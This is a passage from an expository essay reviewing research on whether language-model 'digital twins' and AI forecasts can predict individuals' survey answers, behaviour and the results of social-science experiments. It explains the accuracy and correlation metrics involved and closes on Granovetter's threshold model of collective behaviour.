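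4. Two weeks later, the person did everything except the interview again.

The researchers also made twins from other information, such as a person's answers to the rest of the survey. To stop the model from copying answers out of the interview, they compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped.

The second round of answers is there because people are inconsistent. A woman who has "some" confidence in the press today may have "hardly any" in two weeks, and it would be unfair to expect a model to match an answer that she doesn't repeat herself. Normalised accuracy allows for this:

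normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right ÷ share of answers the person repeats

Normalised accuracy can be very misleading. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answers 85% of the time. A model that predicts yes for everyone is 80% accurate, and its normalised accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.94. The model scores nearly as well as a perfect copy of each person would, even though it uses no information about any individual.

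Something similar happened with a survey question about whether a police officer may hit a citizen who shouts obscenities. In Park and colleagues' first analysis, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the twins gave the right answer for 94% of people, for a normalised accuracy of 1.0. But the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was −0.01, where 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means none, so the twins' answers gave no indication of which few people dissented. For marital status, by contrast, the accuracy was 97% and the correlation was 0.96.

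Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. If a woman would say yes on nine days out of ten, her answers on two different days match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. A machine that knew her settled views could therefore predict her answers better than her own earlier answer does.

### What the interviews added

In the revised paper, Park and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, with normalised accuracy worked out from the averages:

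| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

The earlier figures from GPT-4o were a little lower. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the interview and surveys, and 0.74 with demographic facts only. Normalised accuracy was 0.80 on the personality questionnaire and 0.66 on the games.

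A fairer scale would put 0 at the most common answer and 1 at the person's own consistency. On that scale, the demographic twins score only 0.05, the interview twins 0.50 and the twins with both sources 0.67 ((72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3)). The best twins therefore capture a good deal about individuals, at least on this survey.

The interview and survey answers also helped the twins predict personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the demographic twins missed people's trait scores by 0.65 on average, the same error as guessing the sample average for everyone. With the interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.47. When people answered the questions again themselves, their scores differed by 0.30.

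The twins predicted people's choices in the games less accurately. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information missed people's choices by 0.29, slightly more than the demographic twins (0.27) or a guess of the average choice (0.28). People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so a more accurate prediction was possible. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

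Five of the researchers have a financial interest in such twins. Three are Simile's founders, one holds equity in Simile, and one co-founded another simulation company. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before either company existed. They have not released the interviews, which are difficult to anonymise, so outsiders cannot check how close the transcripts come to the survey questions.

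### Nineteen new studies

Other researchers have used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The last round repeated 88 earlier questions, so the dataset also shows how consistently people answer. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the first digital twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% as accurate as the people's own repeated answers.

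*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies that tested twins of the same people on subjects the original questions had not covered. The 23 researchers invited the participants back and gave the same questions to each person and to that person's twin, which ran on GPT-4.1. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

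They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a man answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale's range and scores 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins with high answers belong to the people with high answers.

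| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers raised its accuracy by about one point out of a hundred over a model that knew nothing about the person. The gain over a model that knew 14 facts about the person was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people (0.197²). Peng and colleagues compare this correlation with the one between height and intelligence.

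The correlation improved more than the accuracy because twins can rank people correctly and still get their answers wrong. Suppose one woman rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and another rates hers at 4. A demographic model might give 3 for both. Fuller twins might give 3 and 5, which ranks the women correctly but is still one point off for each.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

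- Too little individuality: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- Stereotyping: the twins' answers were closer still to those of the model with only demographic facts.
- Unequal accuracy: the twins did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
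- Slanted opinions: the twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more favourable to technology, for instance to hiring by algorithm.
- Too much rationality: the twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions, whether or not the person did.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found cases where digital twins gave answers that reflected more knowledge than the people they modeled had. Psychologists sometimes mention a high or low number before asking people how many African countries there are, which pulls people's guesses up or down. Twins that ran on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

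### Why the headline figures clash

The same people's twins looked 88% as good as the people themselves in one test and nearly useless in another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain this by comparing the twins with a simple baseline that uses no information about the individual and predicts each person's answer from the average of the other participants' answers to the same question. On the original Twin-2K-500 test, as they reconstructed it, the baseline was 92.6% as accurate as people's repeated answers, while the twins were 89.0% as accurate.

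The average also beat the twins by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 in the three other public datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined.

This comparison puts the twins at a disadvantage in one respect, because the average is calculated from people's answers to the question, which the twins don't have. There is no such average for a question that nobody has been asked. But Ahn and colleagues were testing whether twins capture individuals, and the average is the right benchmark for that.

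They then looked only at how people differ from the average. Each answer splits into four parts:

answer = average for the question + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise

A man may rate nearly everything generously (his general tendency) but detest opera (his reaction to one question). Noise is whatever changes when he answers again. Because the Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues could estimate the size of each part:

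| Part of the differences between people | Share |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
| Reaction to the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

About 61% of the differences between people on these questions lasted at least a few weeks. The AI twins accounted for only 5.3% of all the differences. They recovered about a third of people's general tendency but only a tenth of their reactions to particular questions, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those reactions.

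The twins did contain some information about the individuals, though only a small part of what there was to know. When Ahn and colleagues gave each person in the 19 new studies someone else's twin, the share of the differences that the twins explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

Most of what the twins missed in people's answers was stable, so a better machine could find it. If the answers had been mostly noise, no machine could have done much better than the average, and Hibbard's "precise answers" about individuals would have been impossible here. Some noise remains, and it would prevent even a better machine from predicting single answers exactly, unless the machine could foresee the moods and slips that cause it.

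Depending on how researchers calculate it, a correlation can also be high when a model has no information about the individual. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 2, 4 and 6, and one woman answers 1, 4 and 7. A model that predicts the averages correlates perfectly with her answers, although it uses no information about her. A correlation across one person's answers can be high just because the model predicts which questions get high answers from everybody. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues originally reported correlations of this kind, which is one reason Park and colleagues' correlations were so much higher.

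Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation on Twin-2K-500. Their twins' answers had medium to high correlations with the people's answers across questions, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

### Questions close to the record

Differences in method explain only part of the disagreement. Park and colleagues' best twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points on the General Social Survey, while the Twin-2K-500 twins did worse than the average. The newer model may account for some of this difference, but the questions probably matter more. Many questions in the General Social Survey concern the circumstances of a person's life, and the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of them and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, if an interview shows that a man is a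 full-time student, a model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within Twin-2K-500. The twins' predictions of each person's particular reactions accounted for 13.4% of the differences between people on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions, although people's reactions were about as stable on both sets. The records, which included people's politics, were more informative about taxes and welfare than about the puzzles and gambles in the other questions.

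The strongest correlations come from a study whose test questions were similar to the data used to build the twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years. On 183 held-out questions, their most accurate twins scored 78.8%, and the highest average correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure from the 19 new studies. The panel asks about topics such as work, family and household equipment, where one answer often predicts another. Kinzinger and Hartmann conclude that firms could make useful twins from customer data they already have.

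Personal writing seems to be a poorer source. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers. The models did best for people near the middle of the scale, where a cautious guess is nearly right, and were less reliable for the very shy or very outgoing. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores instead of the posts, it could give answers that matched them, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It therefore had more trouble inferring personality from the posts than answering according to a known personality.

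For *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they worked, then asked the workers and their AI twins to judge ideas for new AI products. Wang and Siu call the twins "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise". A company could have used the twins to learn roughly how opinions were spread, but not which worker held which opinion.

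A machine that talked with people all day would have relevant information on many more topics than any of these twins had. It would do best on questions close to what it had already heard and worst on new kinds of questions, which Stafford thinks are the ones people most want answered.

### Whether more data, training or newer models help

People who find twins promising have three main replies, and the evidence supports each of them in part.

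The simplest way to capture the person rather than the average is to collect more about each person. Park and colleagues' twins were about three points more accurate when they had both the interview and the survey answers than when they had only one. More information also corrected some of the distortions. The demographic twins matched the answers of a generic model more often than those of the real person (75% against 61%), while the twins with the most information matched the real person more often (73% against 64%).

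But more of the same information soon adds little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins improved with each addition of survey answers, but by less each time. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, said in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview doesn't come close to capturing a whole person. If so, capturing the rest may require a different kind of record. Park and colleagues suggest adding observations of what people do.

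A better choice of information might also help. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of closely related answers predicted personality nearly as well as all the information they had. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a way to build this selection into the twin, by learning which earlier answers should count for a given question and in which direction they should move the prediction. Ahn and colleagues found that an ordinary statistical model explained 15% of the differences between people from the Twin-2K-500 records, compared with the twins' 5%. The model had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. Even so, its result shows that the records contained more about individuals than the twins had used, which is a reason to expect some gains.

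Another reply is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's actual answers. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in the study. The same training with only demographic facts reached 62.2%, so the gain depended on knowing more about each person.

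Fine-tuning has helped much less on new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 experiments it had not seen. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, its predictions for the 19 new studies became almost as varied as people's real answers, but they contained less information than before about who would give which answer.

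The remaining reply is that newer models will do better. The record so far is mixed:

| Study | Models | Did newer or stronger models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes on the social survey, by about 4 points, and on personality; not clearly in the games |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, Centaur | No; GPT-4.1 did best overall |
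| Zhang and Ma | Several, including DeepSeek V3 and V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 Max | Not in accuracy (68 to 72% for all); V4-Flash reproduced more human biases |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Three open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 | They did not compare generations |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral | GPT-4 was steadier, but no model was reliable |

Wang and colleagues likewise found that newer models improved some results without reliably providing more information about individuals. Even the four-point gain from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence for Hibbard than it looks, because the demographic twins, which had almost no information about the person, gained about as much as the twins with the interview and surveys. The difference between the two gains was 0.2 points, within the margin of error. The newer model was better at predicting how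 Americans answer surveys, but no better at using what a particular American had said.

This agrees with Park's remark that larger models have more or less stopped improving at simulating people. But it covers only two models and one survey, and a superintelligence might well learn to use personal information that these models do not.

### A test on behaviour

Nearly all of these results concern survey answers, and a twin that predicts them may only have learned how a person describes herself. A woman may say in a survey that she cares about the poor and then give nothing to charity. To know her as Hibbard imagined, a machine would have to predict what she does, especially when she acts differently from people much like her.

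Researchers could test this with several thousand volunteers who agreed to share records of their spending, travel and working hours. For each volunteer they would find other people of the same age, sex, education, income and politics, and use that group's average as the rival prediction. The twins would make their predictions in advance, and the researchers would score them as with R², but with the average for similar people in place of the average for everyone:

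score = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − tᵢ)² ÷ Σ(yᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is what person i did, tᵢ is the twin's prediction and gᵢ is the group's average. A score of 0 means the twins did no better than treating each person as typical of the group.

Suppose a woman gives £70 to charity one month, while similar people give £30 on average. Her AI twin predicts £60, a squared error of 100, whereas using the group average as the prediction gives a squared error of 1,600. A man in the same group gives exactly £30, but his twin predicts £50, so the twin's squared error is 400 and the average's is 0. Together the two twins score 1 − 500 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 0.69. The woman's twin correctly predicted that she would give more than average, but the man's twin wrongly predicted the same of him.

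The volunteers would have to make some choices twice, so that researchers could tell stable differences from noise, and some choices unlike anything in their records. High scores on the new choices would be much better evidence for Hibbard than high scores on familiar ones, which the twins could get by learning people's habits. Park and colleagues' money games are the closest test so far, and in those games two hours of conversation did not help the twins at all.

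## Whether AI predicts social experiments better than social scientists

The result of most experiments is a difference between two averages, so a model that describes each participant badly can still predict it. If one woman's digital twin is too generous and another's is too stingy, the errors can cancel in the group average. AI might therefore answer causal questions about whole populations long before it can describe any individual accurately. Researchers can test this by comparing models' and social scientists' forecasts of the same treatment effects.

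### How well social scientists forecast

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict the findings of studies. They had results for 66 of the projects. The platform has over 53,000 forecasts from more than 4,700 people.

On average, the forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference, and more confident people were less accurate. Some forecasters did consistently well across studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt show that giving those people more weight and shrinking the predicted effects can improve a combined forecast.

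*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists never consistently beat simple rules of thumb and often did worse. They also overestimated how well interventions work and how often published findings hold up when someone repeats the study. An AI that only matched the experts might therefore not predict very well.

### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

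The best-known comparison is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In such an experiment, a random part of the sample might read a text about vaccines, after which everyone answers questions on the subject. The original researchers had preregistered all 70 experiments, filing their plans before they began.

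The team used OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, in four steps:

1. They made up participants, each with an age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*.
2. They showed GPT-4 one such profile, the material from one arm of the experiment and the answer scale, and asked how this person would respond.
3. They repeated this across the profiles and the arms.
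4. They compared the simulated answers between arms, and the difference was the predicted treatment effect.

The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports a correlation of 0.85 from an earlier version of the study, which had 476 effects. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed the published archive and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

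GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Pooling averages many people's guesses, which cancels some of their errors, so GPT-4 was probably more accurate than most of those people would have been alone. The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. The people must therefore have known something that GPT-4's predictions did not capture.

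Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4 directly with experts on 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many interventions at once. Across 606 effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the results less strongly than in the survey experiments, but about as strongly as the pooled predictions of experts. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar result for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

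GPT-4 was thus roughly level with a panel of social scientists, at least when the task was to say which effects would be larger.

### The right order and the wrong sizes

A correlation shows whether predictions rise and fall with the results, but it ignores their size. Suppose three leaflets raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. With pᵢ for the predicted effects, mᵢ for the measured ones, and bars for their averages, the correlation is

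r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) ÷ √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²) = 4 ÷ √(8 × 2) = 1

The correlation is perfect, but every predicted effect is twice the real one. The predictions are off by 1, 2 and 3 points, the same errors as predicting that none of the leaflets would have any effect.

GPT-4's predictions had this fault. taz reports that they were about twice as large as the real effects, and that human forecasters exaggerated too. Shao and colleagues scored the predictions in a way that takes size into account:

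score = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − mᵢ)² ÷ Σmᵢ²

This score works like R², except that the baseline is a forecast of no effect. The leaflet predictions score 0, and GPT-4's scored 0.10. When Shao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the score rose to 0.66. Anyone with enough real experiments to estimate the factor could therefore easily correct most of GPT-4's error.

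The same factor may not work elsewhere. Shao and colleagues also used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate an experiment in which Americans learned that 79% of other Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The real participants' beliefs about what others think and do moved by 0.351 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). The simulated participants' beliefs moved by only 0.065, so halving that prediction would have made it worse.

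How much this matters depends on the decision. A charity that has already paid for one leaflet and is choosing the best of three needs only to know how they rank. A government deciding whether to run a campaign needs to know the size of the effect, because each point costs twice as much if the campaign gains 3 points rather than 6.

Miller describes one remedy from the Stanford sociologist David Broska, who runs a small pilot with human participants and the same experiment with a model. Comparing the two shows how far the model's cheap predictions can replace expensive human answers, and the statistical method keeps the model's errors from biasing the result.

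### Newer models and economic trials

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested much more recent models. Vivalt, who is also one of the two economists who carried out the analysis of human forecasts, gave the models the plans that researchers had registered for their trials and asked directly for the size of each effect, without simulating participants. The models had no internet access. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026.

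She measured effects in standard deviations, so that she could compare school grades with incomes or purchases. For the 21 papers released since May 2026, which supplied 862 questions, the average squared errors were:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
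| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 each |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Half of Astra's forecasts missed by 0.053 standard deviations or less. Part of the error comes from the experimental results that Vivalt compared the forecasts with, because the experiments measured effects on limited samples. Where she could estimate this sampling error, removing it reduced Astra's average squared error by nearly two fifths, from 0.0236 to 0.0145.

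The models also exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had. For the three newest models, the slope relating forecasts to results was between 0.86 and 0.90. A slope of 1 would mean no exaggeration, and GPT-4's tendency to double the size of effects would correspond to a slope of about 0.5. It isn't clear whether the improvement comes from the newer models, from asking for the effect directly or from the kind of experiment.

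Each model also gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. Errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider, so a policymaker could tell which forecasts to trust least. This is a considerable success, but one in estimating probabilities, as we would expect if the second view is right.

Vivalt compares the models with simple rules, not with economists forecasting the same trials. She also compares them with earlier research on development programmes, which used the combined results of past studies of a programme to predict the next study's result, with a median error of 0.093. Astra's error of 0.053 is much lower, but the two sets of studies differ, so the comparison is rough and does not show that Astra forecasts better than the best economists.

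Vivalt's sample may also be unusually easy to predict. She started with 14,103 questions, but most dropped out because no published result matched them closely enough or the result was in an unsuitable form. The remaining papers had detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Vivalt takes this as a reason for researchers to write fuller plans, though she accepts that studies with long plans may differ in other ways.

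### Results the models may have seen

A model trained on a paper's results can repeat them without predicting anything. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations remained high. Hewitt told Miller that many people would have expected the model to fail on experiments it had never seen.

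He also said that newer models are harder to check, because their training data include more recent studies and some search the web. To address this, Vivalt used only results that came out after each model's cut-off date and prompted the models to report any results they had memorized. They reported none for the papers she kept, but some for papers she had already excluded because the findings were public earlier. She also removed the most accurately predicted papers, up to half of the sample, in case leaked results explained the accuracy. The models' predictions were still more accurate than using the average effect of the other papers.

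A model can recognise an experiment without recalling its result. In the study of beliefs about global warming, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts, but it never gave the correct published figure when Shao and colleagues asked for it without describing a participant. The large error in its simulation also suggests that it was unlikely to be copying the published result.

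Memorisation is thus a poor explanation for the results as a whole, but a new experiment can resemble old ones. A model that has read reports of fifty trials of reminder letters needs little understanding of people to predict the result of another. In taz's article, the sociologist Josef Brüderl worries that if researchers publish simulated results and later simulations learn from them, errors will compound in a degenerative process.

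### Realistic answers and wrong effects

A close match between simulated and real people's answers is weak evidence that a model can predict treatment effects, though companies that sell simulated people often point to such matches. Suppose 50% of real people support a tax, and 53% support it after reading an argument for it. A model that predicts 40% and 43% underestimates support by 10 points but gets the argument's 3-point effect exactly right. Another model that predicts 51% both times is much closer to the real levels of support but predicts no effect.

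Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments*, found that this happens in practice. They simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 ways to change people's beliefs and behaviour on climate change in 62 countries. For comparison, they used two standard regression models that learned from human data. On a scale from 0 to 100:

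| | Typical miss on a person's answer | Typical miss on a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Two regression models | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were twice as large. The predicted effects were barely more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic (the two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.10).

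Attempts to make the predicted answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar people, the predicted answers came closer to the real ones, but for environmental action the error in the predicted effects rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points for Google's Gemini model and from 8.4 to 44.2 for Anthropic's Claude model. Asking the models to reason from a psychological theory of values and norms reduced the errors in most cases.

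Behaviour was harder to predict than opinion. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11), but among those simulated by OpenAI's model the correlation was 0.39. The model seems to have predicted actions as though they followed from opinions. When Li and Ji reversed the message of an intervention, the model's predictions for opinions generally moved in the right direction, but its predictions for action followed no clear pattern. Park and colleagues' twins similarly predicted survey answers much better than choices in games played for money.

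The three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and old by the standards of 2026, so the size of their errors may be a poor guide to the best models now. The distinction between answers and effects still applies to any model, but it is not an objection to the work of Ashokkumar and colleagues or Vivalt, who compared predicted effects with measured ones.

### Why one match proves little

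Shao and colleagues show why a simulation that reproduces the effect found in a famous experiment, as a company might say its own did, is less impressive than it sounds. Many real effects are close to zero, so a forecaster who always predicts "no effect" will come close to them too.

A prediction by GPT-4 counted as a match if the predicted and measured effects were reasonably certain to lie within 0.20 standard deviations of each other. GPT-4 had 58 matches in the 156 comparisons. In 42 of those 58, a forecast of no effect would also have matched. A simulation that ignored the interventions but gave answers as noisy as GPT-4's would have had about 61 matches.

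The remaining 16 matches are better evidence, because a forecast of no effect was wrong in those cases. The simulation that ignored the interventions would have produced only one or two of them by chance. GPT-4 was therefore responding to what the participants read, but this is clear only from the large collection of experiments, not from any single match.

### Training on past participants

Another way to improve simulations is to train models on real participants' answers. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The team included Park and Bernstein, two of Simile's founders. Each entry contains a participant's demographics, the version of the experiment they saw, a question and their answer. The researchers fine-tuned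 two open models to predict the answer from the other three items.

They judged the models mainly by how far, on average, the predicted answers in each arm would have to move to match the distribution of real answers. If everyone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts that everyone will answer 4, the distance is one sixth of the scale.

On experiments it had not seen, the better model's predictions were 26% closer to the real answers than before its training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When the model was trained on some arms of an experiment, its predictions for the other arms improved by 71%. A researcher who has tested three slogans could therefore expect more help from it in predicting the results for a fourth than for a new subject.

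Kolluri and colleagues argue that the spread of answers in each arm is the right target, because every estimate of a treatment effect depends on it. But Li and Ji's results show that a model can get better at predicting the answers while getting worse at predicting the difference between arms. The 26% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the model became at predicting effects.

The gains are also weak evidence that AI can predict individuals. Kolluri and colleagues note that people with the same demographics may answer differently, so some of the error is irreducible. Plain training on the answers best matched their spread, while a method that contrasted pairs of answers best predicted single participants. The trained model that Ahn and colleagues examined explained almost none of the differences between people in new experiments, and it probably learned from this same collection.

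Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, learned from more data about each person. Its training set has over 10 million choices, about 170 per participant. But Kolluri and colleagues point out that this dataset covers a narrower range of subjects than social science does and leaves out demographic information. A model trained only on these choices would have little basis for predicting how an argument about taxes would affect older voters.

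A model can also predict a choice in such an experiment without knowing much about the person making it. If a participant has picked the same slot machine five times in a row, she will probably pick it again, whatever her reasons. Centaur also did no better overall than GPT-4.1 in Peng and colleagues' tests of twins.

Stafford's objection to patterns without causes applies to both Centaur and GPT-4, and Bickley gives a similar warning about GPT-4's forecasts. Hibbard's investor could manage with accurate forecasts alone, but his social worker would also need to know the causes when facing a problem unlike any in the data.

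### From averages to persons

Suppose an AI had correctly predicted, before any experiment, that the reminder letter to voters would raise turnout by exactly 3 points. It would have estimated the letter's average effect better than any social scientist could. But neither the prediction nor the experiment would show which people voted because of the letter, or whether it discouraged others from voting.

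A model could get closer to individuals by predicting effects for smaller and smaller groups, such as young men, and then young men who skipped the last election. The evidence for predictions at this level is less encouraging. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a letter works on the young but annoys the old. Bickley adds that GPT-4 generally did well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, though some differences in accuracy favoured white and Republican samples.

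Success in these tests therefore supports a modest version of Hibbard's claim, that a machine could become much better than any human at social statistics and could give a government an estimate of a policy's average effect before anyone had tried it. To know society person by person, the machine would have to predict effects on individuals, which almost none of these experiments can measure.

### Forecasts in unfamiliar settings

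Field experiments, which study people in ordinary life, give an early indication of how well AI predicts behavior in less familiar settings. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether language models could predict the results of published field experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports an accuracy of about 78% across 276 experiments, and *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that the predictions were worse for studies on gender and for studies outside the West.

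A stricter test would use experiments that have not started. Researchers would register forecasts from AI models, from experts who know the place and subject, and from simple rules such as "the same effect as in the most similar past trial". Because no results would exist yet, the models could not have had access to them. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a preregistered, forward-looking test, but of survey wording rather than treatment effects.

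The organisers would choose some experiments much like earlier ones, such as another reminder letter in an American city, and others with few precedents, such as a new kind of village court in a region where nobody has run a trial. They would rate how unfamiliar each experiment was before seeing any forecast, and score the forecasts on the sizes of the effects as well as their order. If the AI kept its lead over the experts in the least familiar settings, it would probably have learned something general about how people respond. If it did no better there than the simple rule, its earlier success would have come mostly from the experiments' resemblance to past trials.

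For some questions, researchers could also test predictions about individuals. They could send one person reminders to exercise in randomly chosen weeks, and after a year they would have a fair estimate of how reminders affect her. An AI that had correctly predicted this effect for thousands of people, including those who exercise less when reminded, would have the kind of causal knowledge that Hibbard described. The method works only for effects that wear off and situations that recur, so it could not show what would have happened if a person had gone to a different school.

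## Whether knowing individuals gives knowledge of what they do together

A person can respond to a reminder letter alone, but fashions, rumours and revolutions spread from person to person. Hibbard expected his machine to foresee these too. In the Omniscience story, the AI knows which ideas will catch on because it knows who influences whom. This requires knowledge of individuals to give knowledge of the group, and even nearly perfect knowledge of individuals can fail to do so.

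### A riot of a hundred or a riot of one

The classic demonstration is *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, in which the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. The risk of arrest in a riot falls as more people join, and thresholds vary because some people want to riot more than others and some fear arrest more.

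Imagine 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone.
2. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins.
3. The person with threshold 2 sees two rioters and joins.
4. This continues until all 100 people are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

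The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the second crowd this happens at once, because 1% are rioting and only 1% have a threshold of 1% or lower.

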